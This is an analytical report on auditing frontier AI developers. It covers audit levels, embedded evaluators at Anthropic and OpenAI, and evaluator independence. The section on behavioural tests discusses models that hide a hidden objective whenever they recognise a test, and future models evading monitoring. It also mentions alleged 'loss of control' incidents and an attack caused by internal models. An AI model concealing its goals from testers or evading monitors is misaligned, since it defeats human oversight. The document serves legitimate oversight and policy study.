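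| Level | Typical access | A conclusion auditors could reach | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks or a few months of testing several versions of a model, with some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between policy and practice, any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
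| 2: moderate | Months of work with internal records, safety cases and staff | The company's own tests gave the same results when auditors repeated them, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years of monitoring, full access to models, authority to examine anything | Compute accounting shows no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
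| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. But even $5 million a year would be less than 0.01% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale, so money alone doesn't explain why deep audits are rare. Companies also have secrets to protect, and few people have the skills to do the work.

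At level 2, auditors check samples, which are more likely to reveal repeated sloppiness than a single hidden act. Suppose a company has 1,000 training runs and auditors examine 50 at random. If staff broke the rules in 20 of the runs, the auditors have nearly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. If the company is hiding only one bad run, their chance of finding it is 5%.

An audit can also be accurate but misleading. Auditors might approve a company's main product while staff use a less restricted model internally, or find the public service secure while the servers that store the model weights are exposed. A company might also relax a filter after the audit. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess whole companies and to specify which changes would invalidate their conclusions.

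They recommended level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027 if serious investment began soon. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that could do the auditing, so they may be inclined to favour more auditing. The proposal is still useful because it requires auditors to state what they haven't checked.

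### What behavioural tests cannot settle

Some safety claims are about the absence of something, such as a hidden objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that testers can't verify such a claim by observing what a model does. A model that conceals its objective whenever it recognises a test produces the same test results as a model with no hidden objective.

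Behavioural tests work well for some claims. One success can show that a model has a dangerous ability, and repeated tests can measure its bias or its reliability at a defined task. But Seth and Sankarapu found that governments increasingly want evidence of things like the absence of hidden objectives. They compared the access to models that independent testers usually get with the access that 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents seem to assume. By their reading, special access arrangements could close the gap for the EU's rules on the most capable models, but the tools now in wide use could not close it for California's SB 53.

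One proposal is to add evidence from inside the model. A linear probe, for example, is a simple statistical test of the numbers a model computes while it writes. It looks for patterns associated with a property such as deception. In a study the proposal cites, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would cause trouble in practice. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that checks 100,000 answers will catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false. Probes also require access to a model's internal workings, which independent testers rarely have. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods aren't yet ready to replace behavioural tests.

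Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that a model would have to hide its objective in every test. If it had a one in 1,000 chance of slipping up in each test, and the tests were independent, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a slip. A clean record is therefore good evidence against imperfect concealment but no evidence against perfect concealment. Evaluators can make perfect concealment less plausible by also testing versions from early in training, before the model was good at recognising tests.

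A developer can also rely less on the model's motives. Testers can instruct a model to misbehave and see whether the company's monitoring catches it. If the monitoring nearly always does, the model may be safe to use even if nobody knows whether it has a hidden objective. I think this is the best answer to Seth and Sankarapu, but it gets weaker as models improve, because a future model might be better at evading the monitors than the one tested.

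### Ways to make claims checkable

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require a claim inventory with every paper that makes a safety claim about a leading model. Authors would list each claim, what it covers, what someone would need in order to check it, and how much of that material they will share. They would normally publish the material. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine it, and the authors would publish a summary and their reasons for withholding the material. Reviewers could challenge those reasons.

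The rule would apply only to papers submitted to the conference. Companies publish system cards and risk reports themselves, so a developer could avoid the rule by putting a safety claim in its system card instead of its paper. Regulators and large customers could close this gap by asking for the same inventory.

Some checks don't happen because neither side will hand over its secrets. The developer wants to protect its model weights, and the tester wants to hide the questions so the developer can't train a model on them. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't look into, can let them run the test without revealing either. Both sides load their secrets in encrypted form, the chip runs a program they have both inspected, and only the agreed result comes out. The chip also signs a record of the program it ran, so neither side can secretly substitute a different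 one.

Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested AI systems inside enclaves on Nvidia chips, using software from OpenMined, but only small systems that were not in commercial use. An enclave can show that a particular model got a particular score, but not that customers get the same model or that the test questions were good. A model may also recognise a test as easily inside an enclave as outside one.

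The simplest remedy is to require developers to list every change to their safety frameworks. California requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to send each update to the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. Zhu argues that a justification isn't enough, because a company can explain why it revised a policy without identifying the promises it dropped, as developers often have done. In nine cases, developers replaced a file's text but kept the same web address or version label.

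A company could produce such a list by running ordinary document-comparison software and explaining which edits matter. The list wouldn't stop the company from weakening a promise, but customers and regulators would know if it did.

### What had begun by December 2026

In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

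On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a different task.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks with employee-like access | Access had begun by 15 October |
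| SecureBio and Accenture | Anthropic | Evaluate models and safety practices | Working with Anthropic by 15 October |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Examine whether models undermine human control, with six people over four months | Announced 16 November, without a start date |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests over six weeks | Due to start in early December |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later test its monitoring | First assessment planned, second provisionally agreed |
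| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Announced 16 November |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

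In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), also known as thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met the pledge. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI could still keep that promise, and Transluce expects to do a deeper assessment in early 2027.

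On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the Transluce pilot has some of the access that level 2 requires but not the months of work. METR may get further at Anthropic. But employee-like access is still less than level 3, because even an employee can't usually demand to see every system and decision.

METR had also done useful work under narrower agreements. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less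 reliable than human researchers.

Government testing also depends largely on companies' cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release by agreement with developers. A developer can refuse to submit a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

The EU has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, appoint independent experts and require access to a model. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, Illinois has an audit law and California has a registry of auditors. The value of a compulsory audit still depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and on how good they are, and registration doesn't guarantee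 their quality.

Courts can also force companies to hand over records. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegations are unproven, but the case could bring out evidence that OpenAI would not have shown an evaluator it invited.

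### How independent are the evaluators?

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it could still lose a valuable partner if it wrote a harsh report. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

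OpenAI's assessors differ in how independent they are of the company. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers, so it looks more like consulting than auditing.

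The companies also control access. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though not just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI must approve them. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reported. This may discourage employees from sharing bad news.

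A dispute in October made that worry more serious. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make evaluators' interviews less useful whatever the reason for the dismissals.

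Companies can also limit what evaluators publish. The companies that took part in METR's risk report approved which private information METR could disclose. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although such models caused the Hugging Face attack. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

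Some of these limits are reasonable. Security researchers also give companies time to fix a flaw before disclosing it, and OpenAI has good reason to screen anyone who will see its secrets. The evaluators have also won some protection. The terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) let Apollo explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If a company refuses something important without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count that against it.

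Mother Jones objects that an investigation isn't truly independent if its subject has the final say on much of what investigators examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which gives it a conflict of interest, but the published terms largely support the complaint. They support it less for METR's planned work on the large training run, because METR would set its own priorities within the access OpenAI allows.

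Even a fully independent team can be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, since six people may find serious problems and still miss others.

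### What financial auditing shows

Financial auditors have had far more access than AI evaluators and have still failed badly. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron for many years and had staff permanently at Enron's headquarters. It approved accounts that hid debts and inflated profits. In late 2001, Enron cut its reported profits for previous years by nearly $600 million and went bankrupt weeks later.

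In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged the accounts, which gave it a reason to overlook problems it had the access to find. Embedded evaluators could face the same conflict if they come to depend on AI companies for money or future access.

After the scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors and banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. But companies still pay their financial auditors, and the board still finds many inadequate audits, so inspection hasn't fully removed the conflict of interest.

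Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly placed some of these factories under a different system. It assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

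The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment mattered by itself. Pollution is also much easier to measure than misalignment. But AI companies could adopt the same basic arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting somebody else choose the evaluators. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require payment to come from a source other than the audited company.

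### Do checks make people trust companies more?

The Gujarat factories became more trustworthy in O'Neill's sense, because they polluted less. Disclosure alone can have a similar effect. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites research on British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the government made them publish the figures in their annual reports.

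Checks can also increase trust. *Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart, 2009) found that people considered a company's environmental and social information more reliable when an outside firm had checked it. But people may not notice how good the check was. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites carrying a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The organisation that issued the seal did little checking, so dubious sites could use the seal to reassure visitors.

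There is much less evidence about AI. Some cynics took the UK institute's findings on Mythos more seriously than Anthropic's, and most Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards. Neither fact shows that people who distrust a company would believe its safety claims if an evaluator endorsed them. Many of these people have never heard of METR, and some may assume that anyone who works inside an AI company is on its side.

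An evaluator's power may matter as much as its access. When Slovic asked students about a nuclear plant, the only event that strongly raised their trust was giving a local board the authority to shut it down. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and the board's safety committee, but under its terms it can't stop a training run or a release.
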